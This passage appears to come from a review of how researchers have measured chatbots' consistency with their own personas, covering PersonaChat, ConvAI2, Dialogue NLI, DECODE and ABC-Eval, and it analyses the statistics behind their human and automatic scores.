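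Standards for contradiction probably change less over time than standards for quality, since an age of 16 conflicts with an age of 18 in any year. The four buttons on Chatbot Arena also show that a test can combine relative and absolute scoring. If the 2016 judges had been able to mark a tie as "both consistent" or "both inconsistent", the same 480 screens would have shown at least roughly how often both systems failed.

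### Consistency without a persona

Li and colleagues defend their modest result by pointing out that the baseline was strong, because its replies represent the consensus of the roughly 70,000 Twitter users in the data. Consensus answers such as "I'm not pregnant" rarely contradict anything else a speaker says, whereas a chatbot that commits to a specific identity can get it wrong.

The scoring makes this harder on the Speaker Model. When the baseline's consensus answers are consistent with each other, the Speaker Model can normally only tie or lose, and Li and colleagues discarded ties, so only its losses on that question pair count. For example, the baseline printed in the thesis gives its age as 16 both times. A speaker whose two ages also match adds nothing to the Speaker Model's score, while one who is first 18 and then 16 adds a loss. The defence is therefore sound, and 56.7% may understate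 what the speaker vectors achieved.

By the same reasoning, a system could pass the test by telling everyone it was an 18-year-old from London, England, who studied business. It would never contradict itself on those subjects, but it would distinguish between speakers no better than the baseline did. The test also needs to check that answers differ between speakers.

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of variety that would work here, 1 / Σp², where p is the share of speakers who give each answer. It equals 1 when everyone gives the same answer, and it equals the number of answers when all are equally common. When the Speaker Model gave home towns for ten random speakers, it answered just "England" for three of them and its other seven replies all differed, so it scores 1 / (0.3² + 7 × 0.1²) = 6.25. The baseline gives everyone the same reply and scores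 1. The Speaker Model is far ahead, although two of its ten replies, "My hometown" and "I was born here", are uninformative. A variety measure therefore needs a safeguard against evasive answers, as in *PICon*, where they lower the consistency score.

Current models can still give a consensus answer even with a detailed profile. Xiao and colleagues gave eight models 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 attributes, and had them rate 131 moral scenarios on a five-point scale. On 17 of the scenarios, one small model gave the same rating for every persona. More detail in the profile may not help. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance between a model's internal representations of different personas. As the descriptions grew from age and gender to much fuller profiles, the average distance in one large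 model fell by nearly 60%.

The 2016 perplexity scores are further evidence that the speaker vectors captured something about individuals. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the words people wrote. A perplexity of 42 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 42 equally likely words. On the Twitter data, perplexity fell from 47.2 for a standard model to 42.2 for the Speaker Model. Vectors that carried no information about their speakers would not have produced that improvement, though some of it may reflect people's slang and spelling rather than where they live or how old they are. Li and colleagues call their gains "not spectacular".

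## Giving the chatbot a written profile: two experiments from 2017 and 2018

The judges in the 2016 experiment had no facts to check a reply against. Other researchers soon solved this problem by first writing a profile for the chatbot, so that anyone with the same profile could mark its replies as right or wrong. Such a test measures fidelity, which is easier to score than coherence but also easier to achieve unhelpfully, by reciting the profile.

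### Six facts and three questions

*Assigning Personality/Identity to a Chatting Machine for Coherent Conversation Generation* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2017) used 9.7 million pairs of messages and replies from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter. The chatbot's profile had six entries, or keys: name, gender, age, city, weight and constellation (star sign). The data did not identify the speakers, so the model could not learn a vector for each one, as the Speaker Model had, and had to get its facts from the profile.

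To reply, the program first decided whether a message called for a fact from the profile, as "how old are you" does and "how are you today" does not. It then chose a key. Finally, it built a sentence around that key's value, such as the age, working backwards from the value to the beginning of the sentence and then forwards to the end.

Training this last step was awkward because the profile's values rarely occurred in real Weibo replies. The version published a year later, *Assigning Personality/Profile to a Chatting Machine for Coherent Conversation Generation* (2018), gives the example of a profile that lists the piano as a skill and a Weibo user who claims to be good at the violin. The program picked out "violin" as the word in the user's reply closest in meaning to "piano", and was trained to build the sentence starting from that word.

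Four people wrote 50 test questions about each key. Qian and colleagues ran 40 sessions per key, or 240 in all. In each session, they asked three randomly chosen questions about that key and collected the replies. A session scored 1 for consistency if all three replies fitted the profile and 0 otherwise. It separately scored 1 for variety if no two replies used the same wording.

| System | Consistency | Variety |
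|---|---|---|
| Plain model, no profile | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Replies with the profile value alone | 58.3% | 2.1% |
| Starts each reply with the profile value | 47.5% | 10.0% |
| Their model, trained from random starting words | 46.7% | 21.2% |
| Their full model | 60.8% | 33.3% |

The plain model scored 2.1%, compared with 60.8% for the model given the profile, but the plain model had never seen the profile. Its score measures how rarely it matched the profile's answers by chance and doesn't measure how often it contradicted itself.

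The scoring rule is also harsh. If each reply is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all three are right is p³. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 72.9%, and one that is right 80% of the time would score 51.2%. Under the same assumption, the scores of 60.8% and 2.1% correspond to a p of about 0.85 and 0.28. The gap between the two models is large either way, but the higher-scoring model would get only about one reply in seven wrong, even though it fails about two sessions in five.

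The three replies in a session were probably not independent, since all three questions concerned the same key. A model that always got the name wrong and everything else right would fail 40 of the 240 sessions and score 83.3% on both sessions and single replies. Without assuming independence, a session score of 60.8% means that between 60.8% and 86.9% of replies were right. The lower limit applies if every reply in each failed session was wrong, and the upper limit if each failed session had just one wrong reply. For the plain model, the limits are 2.1% and 67.4%.

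The rule still has some merit, because a user who hears two different ages in three answers has noticed a contradiction, and it doesn't help much that two of the three were right.

### A bot that only recites

The second row of the table is the most instructive. This system used the same program to decide whether a message called for a profile fact, and if so, it replied with only the value. If asked its age, for example, it would answer with just the number. It scored 58.3%, only 2.5 percentage points below the full model. That difference is about six sessions out of 240, which could easily be luck.

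The consistency score does not penalise a bot for formulaic replies. Qian and colleagues evidently anticipated this problem, because they also scored variety. The reciting bot varied its wording in 2.1% of sessions, compared with 33.3% for the full model. Their sentence-building method therefore mainly made the replies less monotonous without making them less faithful to the profile. Most of the fidelity came from having a profile and looking up the right entry.

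Much of the remaining error probably came from failures to look up the right entry. On the questions and other messages written for the test, the program correctly decided whether to use the profile 82.0% of the time and chose the right key 70.5% of the time.

In one sample session from Qian and colleagues, the model did more than recite its profile. It gave its age as three, replied "I'm not yet" when asked whether it was 15, and then gave its age as three again. The middle reply contains no number, so a judge has to infer that it fits the profile.

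Qian and colleagues also tested single replies, using the 300 questions and another 300 messages that did not call for a profile fact. Two people judged whether each reply was natural, whether it was a logical response, and whether it was correct according to the profile. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.46 for naturalness, 0.75 for logic and 0.82 for correctness. The higher agreement on correctness makes sense, since checking an age against the profile takes less judgement than deciding whether a sentence sounds natural.

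The gap in raw agreement was probably smaller than the gap in kappa. Across the five systems, the judges marked an average of about 84% of replies as natural, 49% as logical and 38% as correct. If both judges used the labels at those rates, the published kappas imply raw agreement of roughly 85% on naturalness, 88% on logic and 92% on correctness. Qian and colleagues give no agreement figure for the session scores.

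### Five sentences about an invented person

A profile with only six keys says very little about a character. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) wanted profiles that people could chat about, so they paid crowd workers to write them. Each worker saw one example, about a vegetarian who likes swimming and whose father used to work for Ford, and then invented a character in five short sentences. The instructions forbade real personal information, so the project avoided the problem of investigating private individuals. The workers wrote 1,155 profiles.

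Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing the character in a randomly assigned profile while getting to know their partner. The resulting data set, PersonaChat, contains 162,064 messages from 10,907 conversations. In an early trial, workers talked about their own characters too much, so Zhang and colleagues told them to ask questions as well. The software also rejected messages that copied the profile.

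Zhang and colleagues worried that models would learn to match words instead of meanings, so they had a third group rewrite every profile in different words. "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan", which means something else but could describe the same person. As they feared, one model lost almost all the benefit of the profile when the wording changed. When it had to pick the real next message out of 20 candidates, it succeeded 34.9% of the time with no profile, 51.1% with the original profile and 35.1% with the rewritten one.

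For the human evaluation, a worker chatted with a model while believing it was another worker, then rated it from 1 to 5 for fluency, engagingness and consistency. The instructions gave "I have a dog" followed by "I have no pets" as an example of inconsistency. In a final task, called persona detection, the worker saw the model's assigned profile and a random one, and chose the one the model was more likely to have been given. Pure guessing would be right half the time.

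Zhang and colleagues collected 100 conversations for each of their main models and also had workers rate other people:

| Speaker | Profile used? | Consistency (1–5) | Persona detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | 4.36 | 95% |
| Model that selects replies from the training data | Yes | 3.44 | 81% |
| The same, without a profile | No | 3.36 | 59% |
| Model that writes its own replies | Yes | 3.14 | 72% |
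| A similar model without a profile | No | 2.98 | 51% |
| Model trained on Twitter | No | 1.95 | 57% |
| Three models trained on film subtitles | No | 1.96 to 2.15 | 35% to 42% |

The human row provides a useful baseline, which the 2016 experiment lacked. People playing a five-sentence character for a few minutes averaged 4.36 for consistency, so 5 was not a realistic target, and 3.44 is closer to human performance than it first appears.

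The profile affected consistency much less than detection. It raised the consistency rating by 0.08 for one kind of model and 0.16 for the other, but individual ratings had standard deviations of about 1.3. With 100 conversations per model, the standard error of each difference is about 0.19 points, so neither gain is distinguishable from zero. Detection rose by 22 and 21 points, each more than three standard errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that access to a profile made the models seem more consistent to workers, but their data support this only weakly.

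A likely reason for the mismatch is that the two questions measured different things. The workers rated consistency before they saw any profile, so they could judge only whether the other speaker's statements agreed with each other. The consistency score therefore measures coherence, and only the detection task involves the profile, although PersonaChat is usually thought of as a test of fidelity to a profile.

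Detection is a lenient measure of how faithfully a model follows its profile, though. In one sample conversation, the model's profile describes an introverted romance novelist who lives on a faraway island and has two cats. The model first denied having pets, then talked at length about writing a love story. A judge without the profile would see nothing wrong with the denial, since pets never came up again. A judge choosing between this profile and a random one would easily pick the novelist. Neither measure would reflect the model's error on one of its five profile facts.

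The models without profiles should have had detection scores near 50%, but two of the subtitle models scored 35% and 38%. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this, and a gap that large is hard to attribute to sampling error alone.

### When detection beat the human score

PersonaChat became the basis of a public competition in 2018, which Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*. Workers again chatted with each system and tried to pick its profile. They chose correctly 98% of the time for the entry from the company Hugging Face, compared with 96% for people. With 100 conversations each, the two are practically tied, but scores this high clearly left the test little room to measure further improvement.

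The systems were still less consistent than people. Dinan and colleagues report that even the best ones often contradicted themselves within a few turns, for example by claiming to be a professional runner and then saying they were not very athletic. Many also repeated their profile sentences nearly word for word, which makes a profile easy to recognise. One team scored 93% for detection but only 1.6 out of 4 for how much workers enjoyed the conversation, the lowest of the six finalists. The winning system scored lower for detection, at 90%, but higher for enjoyment, at 3.11.

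The original experiment had shown a hint of this trade-off. Giving the reply-selecting model a profile lowered its engagingness score from 3.88 to 3.50. This drop was larger than the gain in consistency and had stronger statistical support.

### Consistent, neutral or contradictory

In a third way of scoring, used in *Will I Sound Like Me?* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2020), judges saw a profile, the conversation so far and a model's next reply. They scored the reply 1 if it was consistent with the profile, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it contradicted the profile. These are the same three categories as in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Other researchers had already applied that task to PersonaChat in a data set called Dialogue NLI.

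Kim and colleagues were testing a way to make existing chatbots stick to their profiles without retraining. For each possible next word, their program estimates how likely a listener would be to identify the right profile from a small set, and adjusts the word's probability accordingly:

new score = (probability that the listener picks the right profile)^α × (original probability of the word)

In an invented example, the chatbot's profile mentions cats, but the chatbot gives "dogs" a probability of 0.5 and "cats" 0.3. A listener would pick the right profile with probability 0.2 after hearing "dogs" and 0.6 after hearing "cats". With α = 2, the scores are 0.2² × 0.5 = 0.020 for "dogs" and 0.6² × 0.3 = 0.108 for "cats", so "cats" now ranks higher.

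The method in effect optimises for persona detection, so its output can make the profile easy to recognise and still be nonsense. With α = 10, a chatbot whose profile described a builder with five cats produced text such as "construction workers earn 5 cats so building houses".

At a moderate setting, the method raised the average consistency rating from 0.53 for the original chatbot to 0.61, based on 250 replies that were each rated by three judges. After a statistical correction for judges who were generally strict or lenient, the figures were 0.44 and 0.52. Kim and colleagues point out that it is trivial to raise consistency by making a chatbot boring, but here engagingness stayed about the same.

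An average on this scale does not show how often a chatbot contradicted its profile. A score of 0.53 could mean that 53% of judgements were "consistent", 47% "neutral" and none "contradictory". It could also mean that 76.5% were "consistent", 23.5% "contradictory" and none "neutral". Publishing the three percentages separately would have shown how often contradictions occurred.

Scoring neutral replies as zero can also place a good reply below a worse one. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the chatbot's profile describes a homeowner in Florida who has spent 15 years at the same company. The other speaker says he is a recovering alcoholic. The adjusted chatbot answers that it works in a company and is a workaholic. The original chatbot says it is sorry to hear that, then claims to be a retired professional athlete. The human in the data congratulates him on trying to recover. A judge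 following the scale would probably give the adjusted chatbot 1, the original −1 and the human 0, so the only fully appropriate reply would score below one that ignores what the man has just said.

*Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that users complained about chatbots, especially one trained with a method called GOLD, that ignored their messages and talked about their own personas instead. Some users found the conversation almost scripted.

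Kim and colleagues do not report how often their judges agreed, but a later study suggests that people can use such a scale fairly reliably. In *Learning to Memorize Entailment and Discourse Relations for Persona-Consistent Dialogues* (2023), four people rated whether replies matched the profile, were irrelevant to it or conflicted with it. Their agreement was 0.671 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, compared with 0.578 when they rated fluency.

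### What the profile leaves out

Because the facts were written down first, researchers could give absolute scores, such as the 39% of sessions that Qian and colleagues' model failed. These scores are still hard to compare across studies because there is no way to convert between 60.8% of sessions, 3.44 out of 5, and 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1.

All the systems in these experiments are long obsolete, and current models have little trouble recalling a profile when asked. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, gave 16 invented identities to three versions of GPT-5.6. Each identity included a "direct parent", the identity that came before it. The models named the parent in all 48 replies when asked for it directly. When asked to describe themselves in four sentences, including where they came from, they named it in only 1 of 48 replies, an omission that a test counting only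 contradictions would miss.

Following a profile for a whole conversation is harder than recalling it. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models an instruction and checked up to 12 turns later whether the models still followed it while answering a new request. The models followed the instruction 93.7% of the time when it was a fact to remember and 89.7% when it was a role or manner of speaking. Across all types of instruction, the model could still restate the instruction in 88.6% of the failures.

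A more basic limitation is that a profile covers very little of a person's life. Five sentences about cats, novels and an island don't establish the speaker's age, home town or education, the same subjects the Speaker Model had trouble with. Sometimes a profile settles a question indirectly. Qian and colleagues mention a chatbot that plays a ten-year-old boy and is asked whether he is married. None of the profile's six keys covers marriage, but his age makes the answer obvious. *PICon* raises a related objection to PersonaChat and most later tests, which is that their questions are unconnected or share only a topic, so they rarely build on earlier answers in a way that would expose hidden contradictions.

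Often the profile contains nothing relevant to the question, so the model has to invent an answer. In *Improving Personality Consistency in Conversation by Persona Extending*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) give an example in which the profile mentions two cats, a cabin by a lake, the colour blue and kayaking. When asked about its family, the chatbot said it was the grandfather of four children, but when asked again, it said it might be single all its life. Liu and colleagues reasonably treat these answers as a conflict, although a grandfather could conceivably give both.

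To address this, they extend the profile during the conversation. When a question falls outside it, their program searches a large collection of profile sentences for one that answers the question and doesn't conflict with the existing ones. This makes a sensible answer more likely, but a judge who checks replies against the original four sentences would still have to call both family answers neutral. The judge would see the conflict only by comparing the two answers with each other.

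## Marking individual contradictions: Dialogue NLI, DECODE and ABC-Eval

A chatbot's answers can be compared by labelling whether two statements contradict each other, instead of rating the chatbot as a whole. Anyone can check or dispute a label on a particular pair, whereas an overall score of 3.44 out of 5 doesn't show which sentence was wrong.

Natural language inference provides three such labels. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, applied them to sentences from PersonaChat, the collection of crowd-written profiles and conversations. Their examples include these:

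| First statement | Second statement | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "it helps me focus for my chess tournaments" | "i like to play chess" | Entailment |
| "my vehicle is older model car" | "i have pets" | Neutral |
| "i have a brother and 3 sisters" | "i have a brother and four sisters" | Contradiction |

Dialogue NLI counts not only logical contradictions but also pairs of statements that the same person would be unlikely to make, such as "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor", which Vinyals and Le's model had produced. A few people are both, so the label depends partly on a guess about what people are usually like.

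### Labels made by rule

The training data contain 310,110 pairs of sentences, too many for people to compare one by one. Crowd workers instead reduced each of 10,832 profile sentences to a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (I, have pet, dog). A program then assigned a profile sentence's triple to a conversation message if the sentence was in the speaker's profile and the message either contained the triple's object or closely resembled the sentence.

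Two sentences with the same triple count as entailment. The rules for contradictions change the relation (from "like" to "dislike"), the object (from "short" to "tall") or a number. Many of the neutral pairs come from two different sentences in one profile, since people who invent a character rarely repeat or contradict themselves within five sentences.

Rules like these mislabel some pairs of sentences. The object rule applies to a relation that covers the city, state or country where someone lives, so taken literally, it would label "I live in London" and "I live in England" as a contradiction.

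Welleck and colleagues had three people label each of the 16,500 test pairs and kept a pair if at least two of them agreed with the label the rule had given it. This left 12,376 pairs, or 75%. They kept 88% of the contradictions made by changing a number, but 67% of those made by changing the object. Nobody checked the training pairs this way, so the classifiers probably learned from many doubtful labels.

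The best classifier still did well, with 88.2% accuracy on all the test pairs and 92.5% on those that were kept. Classifiers evidently need training on statements people make about themselves to judge such statements well, since one trained on descriptions of photographs scored only 47% on the kept pairs, where always choosing one label would have scored 35%.

### Moving contradictory replies down the list

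The classifier can also make a chatbot more consistent. The chatbot in this experiment scored a list of ready-made replies and chose the highest. Welleck and colleagues lowered the score of any reply that seemed to contradict the profile:

new score = s − λ(s₁ − s_k)c

Here, s is the reply's original score, s₁ is the highest score on the list, and s_k is the k-th highest. The term c is the classifier's confidence that the reply contradicts a profile sentence, or 0 if it finds no contradiction. They set λ to 1 and k to 10.

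In one example from Dialogue NLI, the profile includes "i love country music" and the chatbot's first choice was "yes. i do not like country though." Suppose the top reply scored 0.26 and the tenth scored 0.06. If the contradiction is detected with a confidence of 1, the top reply loses 0.20 and its score falls to 0.06, the same as the tenth reply's.

Dialogue NLI tested this method on lists of 31 replies, ten of which were planted contradictions. With the classifier, the share of first choices that were contradictions fell from 32.5% to 9.0% for statements about possessions, and from 17.6% to 4.1% for likes and dislikes. But the planted contradictions and the classifier's training data came from the same triples, so human judges were a fairer test.

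Crowd workers held 100 conversations with each version of the chatbot. Afterwards they saw its profile, gave the chatbot an overall score from 1 to 5 for how well it had represented that profile, and marked individual replies as consistent or contradictory. A reply counted as contradictory if it conflicted with either the profile or an earlier reply, so the count combines fidelity to the profile with coherence between replies.

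Some judges mark more contradictions than others, and a chatbot that happens to get the strict ones will look worse than it is. Welleck and colleagues corrected for this with a Bayesian model, which estimates the chatbots' and judges' tendencies together from all the marks. It assumes that

probability of a mark = 1 / (1 + e^−(M + A + T))

where M is the chatbot's tendency to contradict itself, A is the judge's tendency to mark contradictions, and T allows for chatbots getting worse as a conversation goes on. In an invented example, M is −1.1 and T is 0. An average judge, with A = 0, would mark 25% of replies. A strict judge with A = 1 would mark 48%, and a lenient one with A = −1 would mark 11%.

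| | Original, raw | Original, corrected | Re-ranked, raw | Re-ranked, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (1–5) | 2.11 | 2.21 ± 0.26 | 2.34 | 2.38 ± 0.26 |
| Replies marked consistent | 24% | 27% ± 7 | 28% | 35% ± 8 |
| Replies marked contradictory | 23% | 25% ± 8 | 19% | 16% ± 6 |

All three measures improved, but the evidence is weak. The ± figures are standard deviations. The corrected contradiction rates differ by 9 percentage points, and the standard deviation of that difference is 10 points if their errors are independent. The raw rates differ by only 4 points, so more than half of the apparent improvement comes from the correction. The raw overall score rose by about 1.4 standard errors.

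The marks are more useful as absolute rates, which the 2016 comparison could not provide. Around one reply in four or five contradicted the profile or something the chatbot had already said.

### Contradictions written to order

PersonaChat is mostly about pets, jobs and hobbies, but people also contradict themselves on other subjects. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced DECODE, a data set for which paid crowd workers wrote contradictions on purpose. Each worker read part of an existing conversation and added one or two messages, the last of which had to contradict something the same speaker had said. The worker also marked the earlier messages involved in the contradiction. In one example, a speaker calls a meal of sprouts and liver disgusting and later says it sounds delicious.

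Workers first had to pass a short test. Each could write at most 20 examples, so that no one person's habits would dominate. They produced 17,713 contradictions.

Three other people then checked some of these. All three accepted the contradiction in 65% of cases, and at most one did in about 16%. Readers often don't agree that something is a contradiction, even when it was written to be one. Nie and colleagues used only the 4,121 unanimous cases for development and testing. This gives clean test data but leaves out borderline cases, such as User 2's business major and psychology studies, where matching human judgement would be hardest for a detector.

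The DECODE paper compared two kinds of detector. One read the whole conversation as a single block of text. The other compared the latest message with each of the speaker's earlier messages separately and took the highest contradiction score. Both were trained on the DECODE dataset. Random guessing would score 50% on the first two tests below.

| Test | Whole conversation | Message by message |
|---|---|---|
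| Conversations written by people | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Conversations between people and chatbots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Written conversations with the contradicted message deleted | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The last row explains the other two. Deleting the earlier message removes the contradiction, but the whole-conversation detector still flagged one about two-thirds of the time. It had apparently learned to recognize the style of messages that people write to be deliberately contradictory, which real chatbot errors don't share.

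### Rare errors and false alarms

The score of 84.7% on chatbot conversations may not hold in practical use, because Nie and colleagues arranged for half of those test conversations to end in a contradiction. In the full conversations, only 381 of 8,933 messages (4.3%) were contradictions, even though some workers had been goading the chatbots into making them.

On the full conversations, the message-by-message detector found 74% of the contradictions, but only 24% of the messages it flagged were contradictions (about 280 correct flags and 900 false alarms). Most flags were wrong mainly because contradictions were rare, not because the detector had become much less accurate. It wrongly flagged about one sound message in ten, and there were more than 20 sound messages for every contradiction. Counting its flags would therefore give about three times the true number of contradictions.

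The same detector was better at comparing chatbots. Its average score for each chatbot correlated at 0.81 with the rate at which people found contradictions, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. False alarms matter less in these comparisons if they affect all the chatbots about equally.

Nie and colleagues also used the detector to choose replies for BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook. The program generated 40 possible replies and moved the ones the detector flagged down the list. The contradiction rate fell from 29.0% to 1.1% when measured by the detector, but only from 31.8% to 25.6% when measured by people. The researchers expected the detector's figure to be too optimistic, because the program had searched for replies that this detector would pass. A detector that has helped to choose a chatbot's replies is therefore a poor tool for measuring how often they contradict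 earlier ones.

### Yes or no for every reply

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) returned to human judges but gave them narrower questions. In their method, ABC-Eval, judges mark whether each reply shows a particular behaviour. One of the 16 behaviours is self-contradiction, where the chatbot contradicts something it said earlier in the conversation.

Students held 400 conversations, 100 with each of four chatbots. One chatbot was a version of BlenderBot that used the DECODE detector to choose its replies. Each conversation had about 30 messages, half of them from the chatbot. Paid judges who had not taken part then labelled every chatbot reply. Other judges rated the same conversations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as consistency, or chose the better of two conversations shown side by side.

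In an early trial, judges had to keep up to nine labels in mind at once and agreed poorly. Finch and colleagues therefore split the work into eight small tasks. One task covered self-contradiction and two related labels, contradicting the user and needless repetition.

Before starting a task, each judge labelled three training conversations that the researchers had written or adapted to cover difficult cases. After each one, the judge saw which labels were wrong and why. The third served as an exam, and for the self-contradiction task, only judges who mislabelled fewer than three turns could go on to the real conversations.

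Self-contradictions appeared in about 5% of replies overall, which is enough for users to notice. If each reply independently has a 5% chance of containing a contradiction, a conversation with 15 replies has a 54% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

The label also distinguished well between the chatbots. With 32 conversations per chatbot, it showed a statistically significant difference for five of the six possible pairs. The 1-to-5 consistency ratings did so for two pairs and the side-by-side choices for one.

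The narrower question itself seems to help, apart from the extra data that 15 labels per conversation provide over one rating. Finch and colleagues also had judges rate every reply from 1 to 5 for consistency, and those ratings separated only two pairs. However, the significance test treats replies in the same conversation as independent, which may make the labels look more certain than they are.

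### Agreement on labels and on ratings

Finch and colleagues expected yes-or-no labels to be more reliable than ratings, and report that judges did agree more on most of the labels. Readers can check this for self-contradiction using two later papers from the same group.

One is *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023), which covers 1,634 replies that two judges had labelled separately. The judges agreed on self-contradiction for 93.1% of replies and flagged an average of 101 each, or 6.2%. Chance agreement is then about 0.062² + 0.938² = 0.884, and kappa is

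(0.931 − 0.884) / (1 − 0.884) ≈ 0.41

In other words, both judges flagged about 45 replies, and only one judge flagged another 113.

The other paper, *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023), reports agreement on ratings and side-by-side choices among judges from the same company. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and can treat a 3 and a 4 as closer than a 1 and a 5. The kappas below for the other labels come from the same calculation as the one above.

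| Subject | Yes-or-no labels (kappa) | Rating from 1 to 5 (alpha) | Side-by-side choice (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Self-contradiction: 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Emotional understanding | Empathetic: 0.51; lacks empathy: 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Relevance | Ignores the user: 0.57; irrelevant: 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Information | Incorrect fact: 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

The labels do better than the ratings in every row, but the gap is smallest for consistency. That gap is 0.05, which could easily be chance with only about 100 conversations judged twice, and the side-by-side choices did better than both. The columns are also not strictly comparable, because the labels apply to single replies and the other judgements to whole conversations.

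Self-contradiction has the lowest kappa of the nine labels in the 2023 data, which is odd because it sounds more objective than empathy. One reason may be that a judge must remember up to 14 earlier replies to notice a contradiction, but only needs the previous message to see that a reply ignores the user. If so, many of the 113 disagreements were oversights, and showing judges the two conflicting statements together would remove most of them.

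The judges who gave yes-or-no labels had practised with feedback and passed an exam, but Finch and colleagues describe no such preparation for the people who gave ratings. Some of the labels' advantage may come from this training rather than from the narrower question. Training can also increase agreement by teaching all the judges the researchers' view of what counts. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) warn in *Common Law Annotations* that high agreement alone does not show that labels are valid or that another team could reproduce them.

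The claim that the label is more reliable is unproven for self-contradiction. The better arguments for using it are that it distinguished more of the chatbots from one another and that it shows which reply was at fault.

### GPT-3.5 with the same instructions

Finch and colleagues also tested whether a language model could do the judges' work. They gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the conversation so far, the next reply and a definition of the behaviour, and asked it to write out its reasoning before answering yes or no. They rewrote the judges' instructions for the model because the originals had worked badly in trials.

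They compared its answers and the DECODE detector's with each human judge's labels in turn. Precision is the share of the program's flags that matched the human's, and recall is the share of the human's flags that the program found. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

| Judge | Replies flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other human | 101 | – | – | 44.3% | 93.1% |
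| DECODE detector | 215 | 22.8% | 49.1% | 31.1% | 86.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 250 | 14.6% | 35.9% | 20.7% | 83.0% |
| Always "no" | 0 | – | 0% | 0% | 93.8% |

The last row follows from the number of replies that the humans flagged. A program that never found a contradiction would have had higher accuracy than a trained person, so accuracy is nearly useless here. The human F1 of 44.3% is a more sensible target than 100%, because a program can't agree with both judges when they disagree with each other.

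GPT-3.5 did worse than the older, specialised detector on self-contradiction, though it was better at spotting incorrect facts. Some of its errors were basic. In one conversation, a chatbot said it had not heard of a certain singer. When the user recommended her latest album, the chatbot replied that the whole album had a distinct sound. GPT-3.5 found no contradiction, on the grounds that the chatbot was giving a positive opinion. Using GPT-3.5 cost about 2 cents per conversation, compared with 29 cents for a person. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

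### What a pair of statements leaves out

Labelling pairs of sentences catches a contradiction only if it lies within a single pair. Welleck and colleagues explicitly exclude contradictions that take more than two sentences to express, so three statements that cannot all be true would go undetected if each pair of them were compatible.

The other speaker's words can matter too, as they did in the 2016 example of "I love beef". The message-by-message detector compares a chatbot's replies only with each other, without the questions they answer. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing the example of a pronoun that refers to something the other person mentioned.

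The rate of contradictions per reply is also misleading for comparing chatbots that differ in how much they talk about themselves. Suppose two chatbots each make 100 replies and contradict themselves about their own lives in five of them. One talks about itself in 80 replies and the other in 20. Both have a contradiction rate of 5%, but the first contradicts itself in about 6% of the replies in which it talks about itself, and the second in 25%. The original ABC-Eval labels included one for replies that share information about the chatbot's life or experiences, which researchers could use to calculate the contradiction rate among those replies.

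## Can crowd workers' judgements be trusted? The 2022 repeat experiment and later evidence

The judges in ABC-Eval practised and passed an exam before their labels counted, but most studies rely on crowd workers with far less preparation. One way to check these workers' judgements is to repeat a study and see whether the results hold up. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) did this with ratings of ten chatbots.

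They were responding partly to problems at the ConvAI2 competition, where Dinan and colleagues had collected ratings from paid workers and from unpaid volunteers on Facebook Messenger and Telegram. Many of the volunteers' conversations were senseless or offensive. One volunteer typed little except "Bye" and gave the chatbot 5 out of 5. The organisers had no systematic way to separate these conversations from the good ones, so they discarded all the volunteers' results and chose the winner using only the paid workers' ratings.

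### One broken chatbot in every six

Ji and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker held six conversations, typing at least ten messages in each. After each conversation, the worker rated their agreement with seven statements from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 100 ("strongly agree"). One statement was "The chatbot was consistent throughout the conversation." Others were about whether it was fluent, stayed on topic or was obviously a robot.

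Five of the six chatbots were real, and the sixth was broken on purpose. It picked a reply at random from old conversations, regardless of the worker's message, and replaced some of the words with words from elsewhere. To a worker who said they loved soccer, it replied "I like but ishuold go, books". Workers talked to the six chatbots in random order and did not know which was which.

Ji and colleagues then tested whether each worker had rated the broken chatbot lower than the other five by more than chance would explain (p < 0.05). They discarded all the ratings of any worker who failed this test. Someone who chose numbers at random would pass at most about one time in 20.

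A more common check is to include a conversation known to be good and see whether the worker rates it highly. But a worker who gives everything a high score passes that check, and Ji and colleagues say many workers try this. Their own check also doesn't require workers to agree with each other, so a worker with unusual tastes can still pass.

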